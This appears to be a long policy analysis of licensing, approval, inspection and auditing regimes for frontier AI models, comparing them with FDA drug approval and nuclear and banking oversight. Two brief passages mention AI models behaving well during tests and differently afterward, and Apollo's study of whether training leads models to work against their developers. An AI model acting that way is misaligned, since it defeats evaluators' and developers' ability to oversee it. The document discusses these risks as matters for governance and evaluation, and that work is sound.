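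By that reasoning, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, because nobody can read the weights as an argument. They think text written with a model is probably protected too, as the user's speech, though the model itself has no speech rights.

On this view, a licensing law looks fairly safe from a free speech challenge because it would restrict the distribution of weights or access to them. But it would also restrict people's access to a tool they use to write and learn. A license for printing presses would plainly raise a free speech problem, even though it would regulate only machinery. Developers would therefore argue that requiring approval for models is a prior restraint, a rule that blocks expression in advance instead of punishing it afterward.

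Courts presume that a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish a document, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat secrecy orders on AI research as classic prior restraints, so the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They classify a requirement to get models approved as an administrative prior restraint, and they expect courts to be more tolerant of it, provided that the law has enough procedural safeguards.

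The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, when a cinema owner challenged a state board that approved films. The Court held that the board had to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, had to go to court and prove its case. A judge who applied this to AI would probably object to any law that let officials delay a model indefinitely without making a decision. A short waiting period would be more likely to survive, especially if officials needed a court order to extend it. Judges who considered model weights machinery rather than speech wouldn't impose these conditions.

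The reason for a refusal also matters. Officials who hold back a model because it can break into hospital servers are regulating what it does. Holding it back because of how it answers political questions would be viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow.

#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away property without due process, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to approval regulation, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and from what point. A company that has never had a right to release its model loses little, legally, when officials ask it to wait. A shutdown after release, like Anthropic's in June, probably raises a more serious due process question, because a company with a product on sale and paying customers has much more to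 lose.

### Why compelled access raises different objections

If a law only required developers to give officials access to their models, they could still release them on schedule. Developers would have no refusal to challenge and little basis for calling the law a prior restraint, unless it also made them wait while officials tested. Their objections would instead be about what the government takes and how it uses it.

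The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in, although they can get one by showing that the visit follows a neutral plan. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to contest a demand before facing punishment. An access law could meet both concerns fairly easily by applying to every model above a set threshold, which would leave officials little room to single out a company, and by letting a developer ask a judge to review a demand before facing any penalty.

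Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a frontier model's weights may be the most valuable thing its developer owns. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of test data it had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data the company submitted after the law gave notice that officials might disclose it. Congress can therefore demand confidential material if it sets clear terms in advance. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. These protections would do little to help a developer if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights from a government network, which is a reason to write a law that lets officials test a model without keeping a copy.

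If officials demanded a version with its safeguards removed, as testers often want, developers could also object that this might require them to build something they would not otherwise have made. Apple faced a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued, partly on free speech grounds, that the government could not force it to write code, but the FBI found another way into the phone before any appeals court ruled.

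## How well does the comparison with drug approval hold?

People most often mention the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the pattern Congress could follow if it required approval for frontier models. Kevin Hassett made the comparison in May 2026, and the White House soon dropped it, but the idea has persisted. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026.

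Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complained that most proposals to model AI regulation on drug approval rest on vague metaphors. They defined approval regulation more exactly, as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. Both parts matter because a regulator can demand tests without having a veto, as under Biden's executive order, or have a veto without demanding tests.

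### How a medicine reaches the market

A company with a new medicine needs the FDA's consent twice, and silence from the agency has opposite effects on the two occasions.

The company first tests the drug on animals, then asks to begin trials on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), its application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", so the trial can start without a reply from the FDA. The agency can impose a hold without going to court. It has acknowledged that 30 days gives its reviewers little time. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot program in which it reviews parts of an application before the 30 days begin, so that companies can fix problems that might lead to a hold.

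Human trials have three phases. Phase I checks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The company then submits all its evidence in a new drug application, which must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, called an indication. This time, if officials say nothing, the company can't sell the drug.

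The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* commits the agency to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new molecules within 10 months, and 90 percent of priority ones within 6 months. Both periods begin after a 60-day filing period, so a decision normally comes 12 or 8 months after submission. A major addition to the application can extend the deadline by three months, but only once per review. The FDA reported meeting all ten of its review targets for fiscal 2024 and was on course to meet eight for 2025.

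Companies pay for much of this work. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, and companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, with some exceptions. A small business can ask the agency to waive the fee on its first application.

After approving a drug, the FDA inspects factories and collects reports of side effects, and it can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Companies are less diligent once their drugs are approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

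### Why a veto might produce better evidence

Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can also dictate how the company tests it. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would need to satisfy itself, so the company tests more. The company also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will need approval for other products. Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

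On this view, the FDA's main achievement is the knowledge companies had to produce to win its approval. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group often critical of the AI industry, cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers also understand their products poorly, and might learn more if they couldn't sell a model without explaining it.

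Under approval, the developer has to work out a convincing test for a danger, and it has more money and more experts than any government office. Under mandatory access, if officials don't know how to test for the danger, the model ships. This difference is a better argument for approval than the more common one, that companies' promises are unreliable. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". That is a reason to make testing compulsory, which mandatory access would also do.

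It is uncertain how much extra evidence this would produce. Leading developers already run many safety tests and publish long reports on them, unlike the makers of patent medicines in 1900. A developer might also learn to produce only the evidence that the application requires.

The fullest proposal for requiring approval before release is *Safe before sale* (2023), from Strait's own Ada Lovelace Institute. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concludes that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommends that developers get approval for the model itself, through a process that includes independent audits, and that regulators in critical fields add a second approval for particular uses. Industry fees would help to fund the regulator. The paper also concedes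 that the exact risks are unclear and that methods for modeling them are poor or nonexistent, which is a problem for a system that would ask developers to prove safety.

*Certified Safe*, another proposal sympathetic to approval, asks for "earnest consideration" of it but lists seven recommendations for governments to pursue first. So even advocates mostly treat approval as something to prepare for.

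### A stated use and a general-purpose model

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, called an indication, rather than certifying that it is safe in general. A chemotherapy drug is a poison, but the agency approves it because the benefits outweigh the harm for patients with a certain cancer. A frontier model has no indication, since the same model writes software, tutors children and summarizes contracts, and no regulator could weigh benefits against risks for every use.

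One response is to regulate how a model is used. In January 2024 the AI Now Institute argued that the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, and faces "potentially intractable" problems if regulators apply it to the underlying model. The FDA itself regulates AI by use. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may require some AI devices to show competence in the clinical tasks they are meant for. The agency has also proposed judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach with some changes. The same model could therefore face much heavier scrutiny in a product that orders drugs than in one that explains medical terms.

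But regulating uses would miss the danger that made governments want early access. A criminal who wants to hack a hospital won't apply for approval, and needs only the general model to do it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the model itself to require approval because a flaw in it spreads to every product built on it.

A gate for frontier models would therefore have to reverse the FDA's question and require the developer to show that its model, with its safeguards, gives little help with a short list of misuses, such as hacking or making biological weapons. The FDA does something similar on a small scale when it reviews a drug that people might abuse, because it can recommend how tightly to control the drug under the Controlled Substances Act. An opioid painkiller can stay on the market despite its dangers because the law restricts who can prescribe or get it. The limited previews of Mythos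 and GPT-5.6 resembled these restrictions more than ordinary drug approval.

### Clinical trials and capability tests

A large clinical trial can measure whether patients who take a drug do better than patients who don't, which is almost exactly what regulators care about. Reviewers also know which harms to look for. Drugs often damage the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning to detect that damage and estimate its probability.

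A capability test measures something further from the harm than a drug trial does. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network with the model's safeguards off and no one defending the network. How often criminals will use the model to break into real companies' networks also depends on the safeguards, the defenders and who has access. The computer scientist Stoica (2026) argued in *Fortune* that regulation should follow what an AI system does in practice, because that matters more than its "intrinsic capability".

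In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemistry is fixed, while a model's behavior depends on how billions of parameters respond to an almost infinite range of inputs. Developers can't predict or eliminate their models' hallucinations (confident false statements), so he doubts that a government program could certify a model as safe. He thinks a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security".

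Lyons's argument holds for a certificate that a model is safe in every respect, but a regulator could ask a narrower question, such as whether the model can hack a network. The British testers established that GPT-6.2 Astra could hack theirs without having to predict everything it might write. Hallucinations have little bearing on that result, since the model succeeded despite them.

His argument is stronger when a test finds nothing. A successful attack proves that the model can attack, but a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong instructions. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous, which a stop order requires, than at showing that it is safe, which approval requires. Carpenter and Ezell add that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterward, a problem drug regulators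 don't face.

Drug trials can also be indirect. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most or all new drugs in some fields are now approved on the basis of surrogate endpoints. These are early measurements, such as whether a tumor shrinks, used in place of measuring whether patients live longer. A score on a hacking test is also a surrogate. Cancer researchers can follow patients for years to see whether smaller tumors mean longer lives, and sometimes find that they don't, but nobody has comparable records linking test scores to damage from cyberattacks. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

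### A fixed molecule and a changing model

An approved pill is supposed to stay the same for decades, and the FDA controls even small changes. When a manufacturing change needs prior approval, the agency aims to decide within four months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which is less time than the FDA's target for reviewing a change such as a new factory. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.6 as a new molecule on the day of its public release in July 2026, the target date for a decision would have been in July 2027.

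Customers also modify models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and either step may add dangerous abilities. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. If every modification needed approval, the regulator would receive more applications than it could handle, but if only new base models did, a developer could make large improvements without approval.

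The FDA already faces the problem of regulating products that change after approval, because medical AI can do so. In KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), Brian Miller, a former agency official, discusses how a 1976 framework for medical devices copes with technology that learns and changes. Since 2022, a device maker has been able to submit a plan that specifies what it will change and how it will test the result. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* also calls for repeated monitoring after release and for special ways to evaluate language models.

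A regulator of frontier models could copy this and let a developer release any update that stayed below set scores on agreed tests. That would work well for minor updates, but it would not help with the releases that officials most want to examine, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities were well above those of GPT-5.6.

### Patients and bystanders

When a drug does harm, it usually harms the person who took it, who accepted the risk on a doctor's advice in the hope of getting better. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital, the attacker benefits and patients who never agreed to the risk suffer. This makes the case for regulating models stronger in one respect, because customers have a direct interest in avoiding medicines that would hurt them but little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to hackers.

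National approval is also less effective for AI models than for drugs. If the FDA refuses a drug that Europe accepts, Americans are still mostly protected from it. An American regulator can't protect them the same way from a model released in another country, because attackers can use it against American hospitals from anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common rules across countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines. If David Sacks was right in May 2026 that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, refusing an American model would at best give defenders a few months to prepare.

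The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that other countries would follow. European rules were once looser than American ones, and Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved toward the American standard instead of weakening it. But that took decades. The FDA also gets help from doctors, pharmacists and insurers, who keep most unapproved drugs away from most patients, while nobody plays a similar role for AI models.

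### Delay and lost benefits

The most common objection to an FDA for AI is that the FDA has done great harm by being slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Hassett's remark, uses beta blockers as its main example. European doctors could prescribe propranolol from 1965, but the FDA didn't approve it for any use until 1968, or for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them when an approved drug kills people, but not when people die waiting for a good one. Delaying a frontier model could do even more damage, because the model might have helped in many fields, including medical research, fraud detection and cybersecurity.

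The essay then contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". This comparison is unfair to the FDA, because those years start when the drug is discovered, and the agency's review normally takes about a year. The trials take much longer, and the FDA is partly responsible for that because it requires them, but a careful company would run some of them anyway.

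The review itself used to be much slower. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's association, the median review in the late 1980s took 29 months, and companies sold more than 70 percent of new medicines abroad first. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees to hire more reviewers. BIO's members pay those fees and get faster reviews in return, so the association isn't neutral, but the FDA's recent record fits its account. Understaffing can also delay reviews at other agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, usually misses its 90-day deadline for new chemicals. Much of the delay that critics blame on approval may therefore come from underfunding.

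Paying for reviewers with company fees could lead the agency to treat companies as its customers. Under the formula in the Federal Register, 20 percent of fee revenue comes from applications and 80 percent from annual charges on approved products, so refusing one drug costs the agency little. An AI regulator would depend on far fewer companies, and losing one could hurt its budget.

#### The case for the FDA's caution

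The deaths that delay causes also have to be weighed against the deaths and injuries it prevents. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at that time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. While the application was still pending, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

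The thalidomide case shows that officials waiting for more evidence can't tell whether they are delaying a harmful drug or a beneficial one like propranolol, but it doesn't make up for the harm caused by delaying propranolol.

#### Competition and lawsuits

Lyons also worries that approval could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than a startup can. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares this concern and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies. At the frontier, a fee like the FDA's would be trivial next to the cost of training a model, and a capability threshold would exempt most startups. Delay is more expensive than the fee, because a company with one product can run out of money during a wait that would barely affect a large rival.

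Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on companies' concern for their reputations. His example is Mythos, which Anthropic tested and held back without any government order. That is good evidence of how Anthropic acted in April 2026, but a less careful developer might have released the same model. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a hospital may never find out which model its attacker used.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) adds the Cato Institute's usual objections to an approval agency, that industry would capture it and that politicians could use it against companies they dislike. But he thinks the White House's informal system might be worse, because the FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds. He would prefer to have neither system, but if officials are going to hold models back, his argument supports a law that limits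 how they do it.

### Twenty models, one of them dangerous

The dispute between Kelsey's defenders and her agency's critics is about two kinds of error that trade off against each other. Suppose developers submit 20 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. The regulator's test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and the regulator holds back every flagged model.

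In an average year, the gate will rightly hold 0.8 dangerous models (80 percent of 1) and wrongly hold 1.9 safe ones (10 percent of 19). About 70 percent of the models it holds will be safe, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. It will also let through 0.2 dangerous models a year, or one every five years, compared with one every year without the gate.

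Whether this is a good bargain depends on how bad each error is. If we count the cost of wrongly holding a safe model as 1, the results are:

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Harm prevented per year | Cost of wrongful holds per year | Net benefit of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | About 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.9 | 78.1 |

Requiring approval before release does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as wrongly holding back a safe one. That is easy to believe for someone who expects a dangerous model to shut down hospitals, but not for someone who expects a few more break-ins of a familiar kind and thinks a frontier model saves lives every month.

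The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the regulator rightly holds 0.16 models a year and wrongly holds 1.98, so the test does more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 12 times as harmful as wrongly holding a safe one. A stricter test is not always better. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and the regulator lowers its threshold so that the test catches 95 percent of dangerous models but flags 30 percent of safe ones. The regulator then catches an extra 0.15 dangerous models a year and wrongly holds an extra 3.8 safe ones, or about 25 for each additional dangerous model caught.

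A real regulator wouldn't know these percentages. A drug trial can enroll thousands of patients, but if only one dangerous model appeared each year, regulators would need decades to learn whether the test catches 80 percent of them or 50 percent. Testers could get a rough idea sooner by deliberately building dangerous models and checking whether the test catches them.

The example has so far assumed that testing takes no time. Suppose instead that every model waits a month for its test and that a wrongful hold adds three more. Wrongful holds then cause a total of 5.7 months of delay a year, while the routine wait causes 20. To justify that delay, a dangerous release would have to do as much harm as delaying one model for about 32 months. Without the routine wait, the figure would be about 7 months. A regulator could therefore gain more by testing while developers finish their own preparations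 than by making fewer mistakes.

Approval should also be compared with access, since developers can act on a warning even if officials have no veto. Suppose that under mandatory access, developers voluntarily hold back three-quarters of the dangerous models that officials flag but only a quarter of the safe ones, because they know their own models well enough to dispute some false alarms. Access alone then stops 0.6 dangerous models a year. Adding a veto would stop another 0.2 but cause about 1.4 more wrongful holds, so it would be justified only if a dangerous release were at least about seven times as harmful as a wrongful hold. If developers ignore every warning, that threshold falls back to 2.4, so the case for a veto is strongest when officials can't trust developers to act on warnings.

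A mistaken release does more harm when the model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. The same test with the same error rates could therefore justify requiring approval for open-weight models but not for hosted ones. This is nearly the reverse of the exemption the White House reportedly chose.

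## How well does the comparison with inspection hold?

People who think drug approval is the wrong pattern for AI often suggest inspection instead. Inspectors visit an organization, or work inside it, and check whether it follows the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared outside evaluation to inspection in a September 2026 essay. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff.

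Inspection can be milder than licensing, but in most of the industries people cite, the inspectors work for an authority that licensed the company or its product and can revoke the license.

### Reactors, banks and aircraft

Running a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC also stations full-time inspectors at each plant, normally at least two. Federal rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. The NRC pays the inspectors, recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, and publishes what they find. A serious finding leads to more inspections and sometimes a fine, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after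 learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, which a review of the reactor's design would not have revealed.

A national bank needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, before it can open. At the largest banks, the office's examiners work on site all year, reading internal records and questioning staff. Their reports are secret, and a bank that publishes one without permission breaks the law. If a bank ignores a private warning, regulators can issue a public order, remove its executives or close it. Because examiners don't need public pressure to make a bank act, secrecy does less harm here than it would to inspectors who can't punish anyone, who depend much more on being able to publish their findings.

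The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, the factory's production system and each finished plane. It can't check every part of a design itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do so on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important facts about the flight-control software from the FAA. They also found that the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing had conflicts of interest. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over who these employees are.

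Licensing makes inspectors' jobs easier because a reactor owner who turns them away risks losing the right to run the reactor, and a bank that refuses to show examiners its books could lose its charter. Amodei's evaluators are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Even if their role resembles that of bank supervisors, Anthropic doesn't need a license that it could lose by turning them away.

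### A private regulator and a soup factory

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) looks like an exception, because it is a private body funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. Leading AI companies proposed a similar body for themselves in 2026, and King & Spalding noted reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the idea with the industry.

A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, so membership works as a license. FINRA can fine its members, bar individuals from the business and expel firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the commission has had a chance to review the decision. A FINRA for AI without legal backing could inspect only the developers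 that chose to join, and a developer that disliked its findings could leave.

An ordinary food factory is the closest match for access without approval. Its owner must register with the FDA and let inspectors in, but can start selling a new soup without permission unless it contains something that needs approval, such as a new additive. The law calls for high-risk factories in the United States to be inspected at least once every three years. Meat inspection is much closer to approval, because Department of Agriculture inspectors must be present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, and the meat can't be sold without their mark.

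Food law combines mandatory access with the power to stop sales. Until 2011, the FDA could only ask companies to recall most contaminated foods, or go to court to have the food seized. Congress then gave it the power to order recalls and to suspend a factory's registration, which stops all the factory's sales. If a similar law covered Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, Alder would have to register and admit inspectors, and could then release its model without permission. If officials learned on day 20 that the model could break into hospital servers, they could order Alder to hold it back.

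Unlike AI inspectors, food inspectors know what they are looking for. A laboratory can test soup for salmonella, and selling contaminated soup is already illegal. No comparable rule limits how good at hacking a model may be. Recalls also work better for soup than for open-weight models.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The danger from Peach Bottom's sleeping operators came from the organization rather than its product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI law should concentrate on dangers of this kind by regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. They say a company usually can't make a drug more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because new attacks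 on it keep appearing and the developer has to keep defending it.

A law of this kind must specify which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier. A spending test is easier to apply than one based on a model's properties, such as the amount of computing used to train it. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released a small model, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly below the computing threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

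Tests based on dangerous abilities have a different weakness. If finding such an ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. The June executive order reduces this problem by having the government run the test, but the developer still decides whether to submit a model.

Regulating the developer also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which is a problem for model approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report regularly on major new abilities it finds, and sooner if it makes a decision that could greatly increase the danger. Rules for the whole company can also cover risks outside any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, or a spy stealing a secret training method and using it to build a powerful model abroad.

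Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to a spending threshold. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. The more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

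Their proposal also leaves open how strict the regulation should be. It could range from only requiring developers to disclose certain facts to something like nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and continuous inspection. Regulating the developer therefore doesn't settle whether it needs permission. It does make continuous inspection more natural, since an inspector can monitor a company all year, including before a model exists.

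### Auditors who can grant a certificate

In June 2026, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, Dean Ball published a more specific plan, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published. The government would certify private auditors, much as it licenses accountants. These auditors would check whether developers follow their own published safety plans and examine how developers use AI to build better AI. One auditing body might specialize in hacking and another in biology.

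Ball prefers private auditors for practical reasons. Government pay scales are too low to attract enough of the right experts, agencies are slow to buy computing power, and the work will probably need new methods, such as continuous audits that themselves use AI. He also thinks other countries would trust a private body more than an arm of the US government. Intelligence agencies would keep testing models for the threats they understand best.

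Certification would be licensing if developers needed it to operate, which Ball treats as one option. If certification were voluntary, the government could reward certified companies, for example by protecting them from some lawsuits or buying models only from them. Ball expects that even without such rewards, an uncertified developer would struggle to get insurance, and banks and other regulated businesses would avoid its models. Financial audits work similarly. An accountant can't fine a company, but a company listed on a US stock exchange must file audited accounts, so it needs an auditor.

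At first, the auditors would check each developer against rules it had written for itself. Ball accepts this criticism, but replies that the leading developers are best placed to write the first rules, since nobody yet knows what a very good set would contain. He hopes auditors would learn enough in a few years to agree on common standards. When he wrote this, he was about to join OpenAI and had a tie to Fathom, an organization that promotes similar auditors. He disclosed both, and neither makes his argument wrong, but they are reasons to want support from people with less of a stake.

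Accounting also shows the risk of auditors depending on the companies they audit for income. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. After Enron's false accounts came to light, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a new board to inspect the auditors. If several AI auditors competed for the same few developers, each would have a reason to be lenient, and Ball's certifying agency would have to prevent that. An August 2026 article in Fortune supported a bill to create outside verifiers. It argued that the verifiers should be separate from the developers, not part of an industry-run body, and predicted that a profession would grow up around the work.

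### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of this now exists without a law. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is funded by donations, and in earlier evaluations it did not take payment from developers, though they let it use their models for free. Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove some confidential information.

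METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

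Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question, but they know they are doing so. This was better than in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting the models. After the Enron scandal, Congress restricted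 a similar mix of roles by limiting the consulting work that accounting firms could do for companies they audited.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with four organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

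One of the four, the nonprofit Transluce, agrees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can have non-public information removed, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

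Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

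METR will separately look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks is close to contract work.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, could spread outside auditing to developers that had not started it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems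 get fixed. The accord adds no legal requirements.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that leading developers already had some of these controls when they signed. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed on some deadlines with the White House. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board committee is softer. Companies "will aim to" have it meet by January 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

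The order of these deadlines is odd, because a company could have an auditor in place a month before it has standards to audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. So a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

The table compares these arrangements with two kinds of government inspection.

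| | Who pays | Who may publish | Can the company block it? | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspector | The NRC, mostly from industry fees | The NRC | No | More inspections, a fine or a shutdown order |
| Bank examiner | The regulator, from fees on banks | The regulator, which keeps examination reports secret | No | A private warning, then orders or closure |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment from Anthropic | METR | Only by redaction | Anthropic decides |
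| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Transluce, on released models only | Only by redaction, for released models | OpenAI decides, and a board committee sees the full report |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | No public rule | No public rule | The board committee should see that it is fixed |

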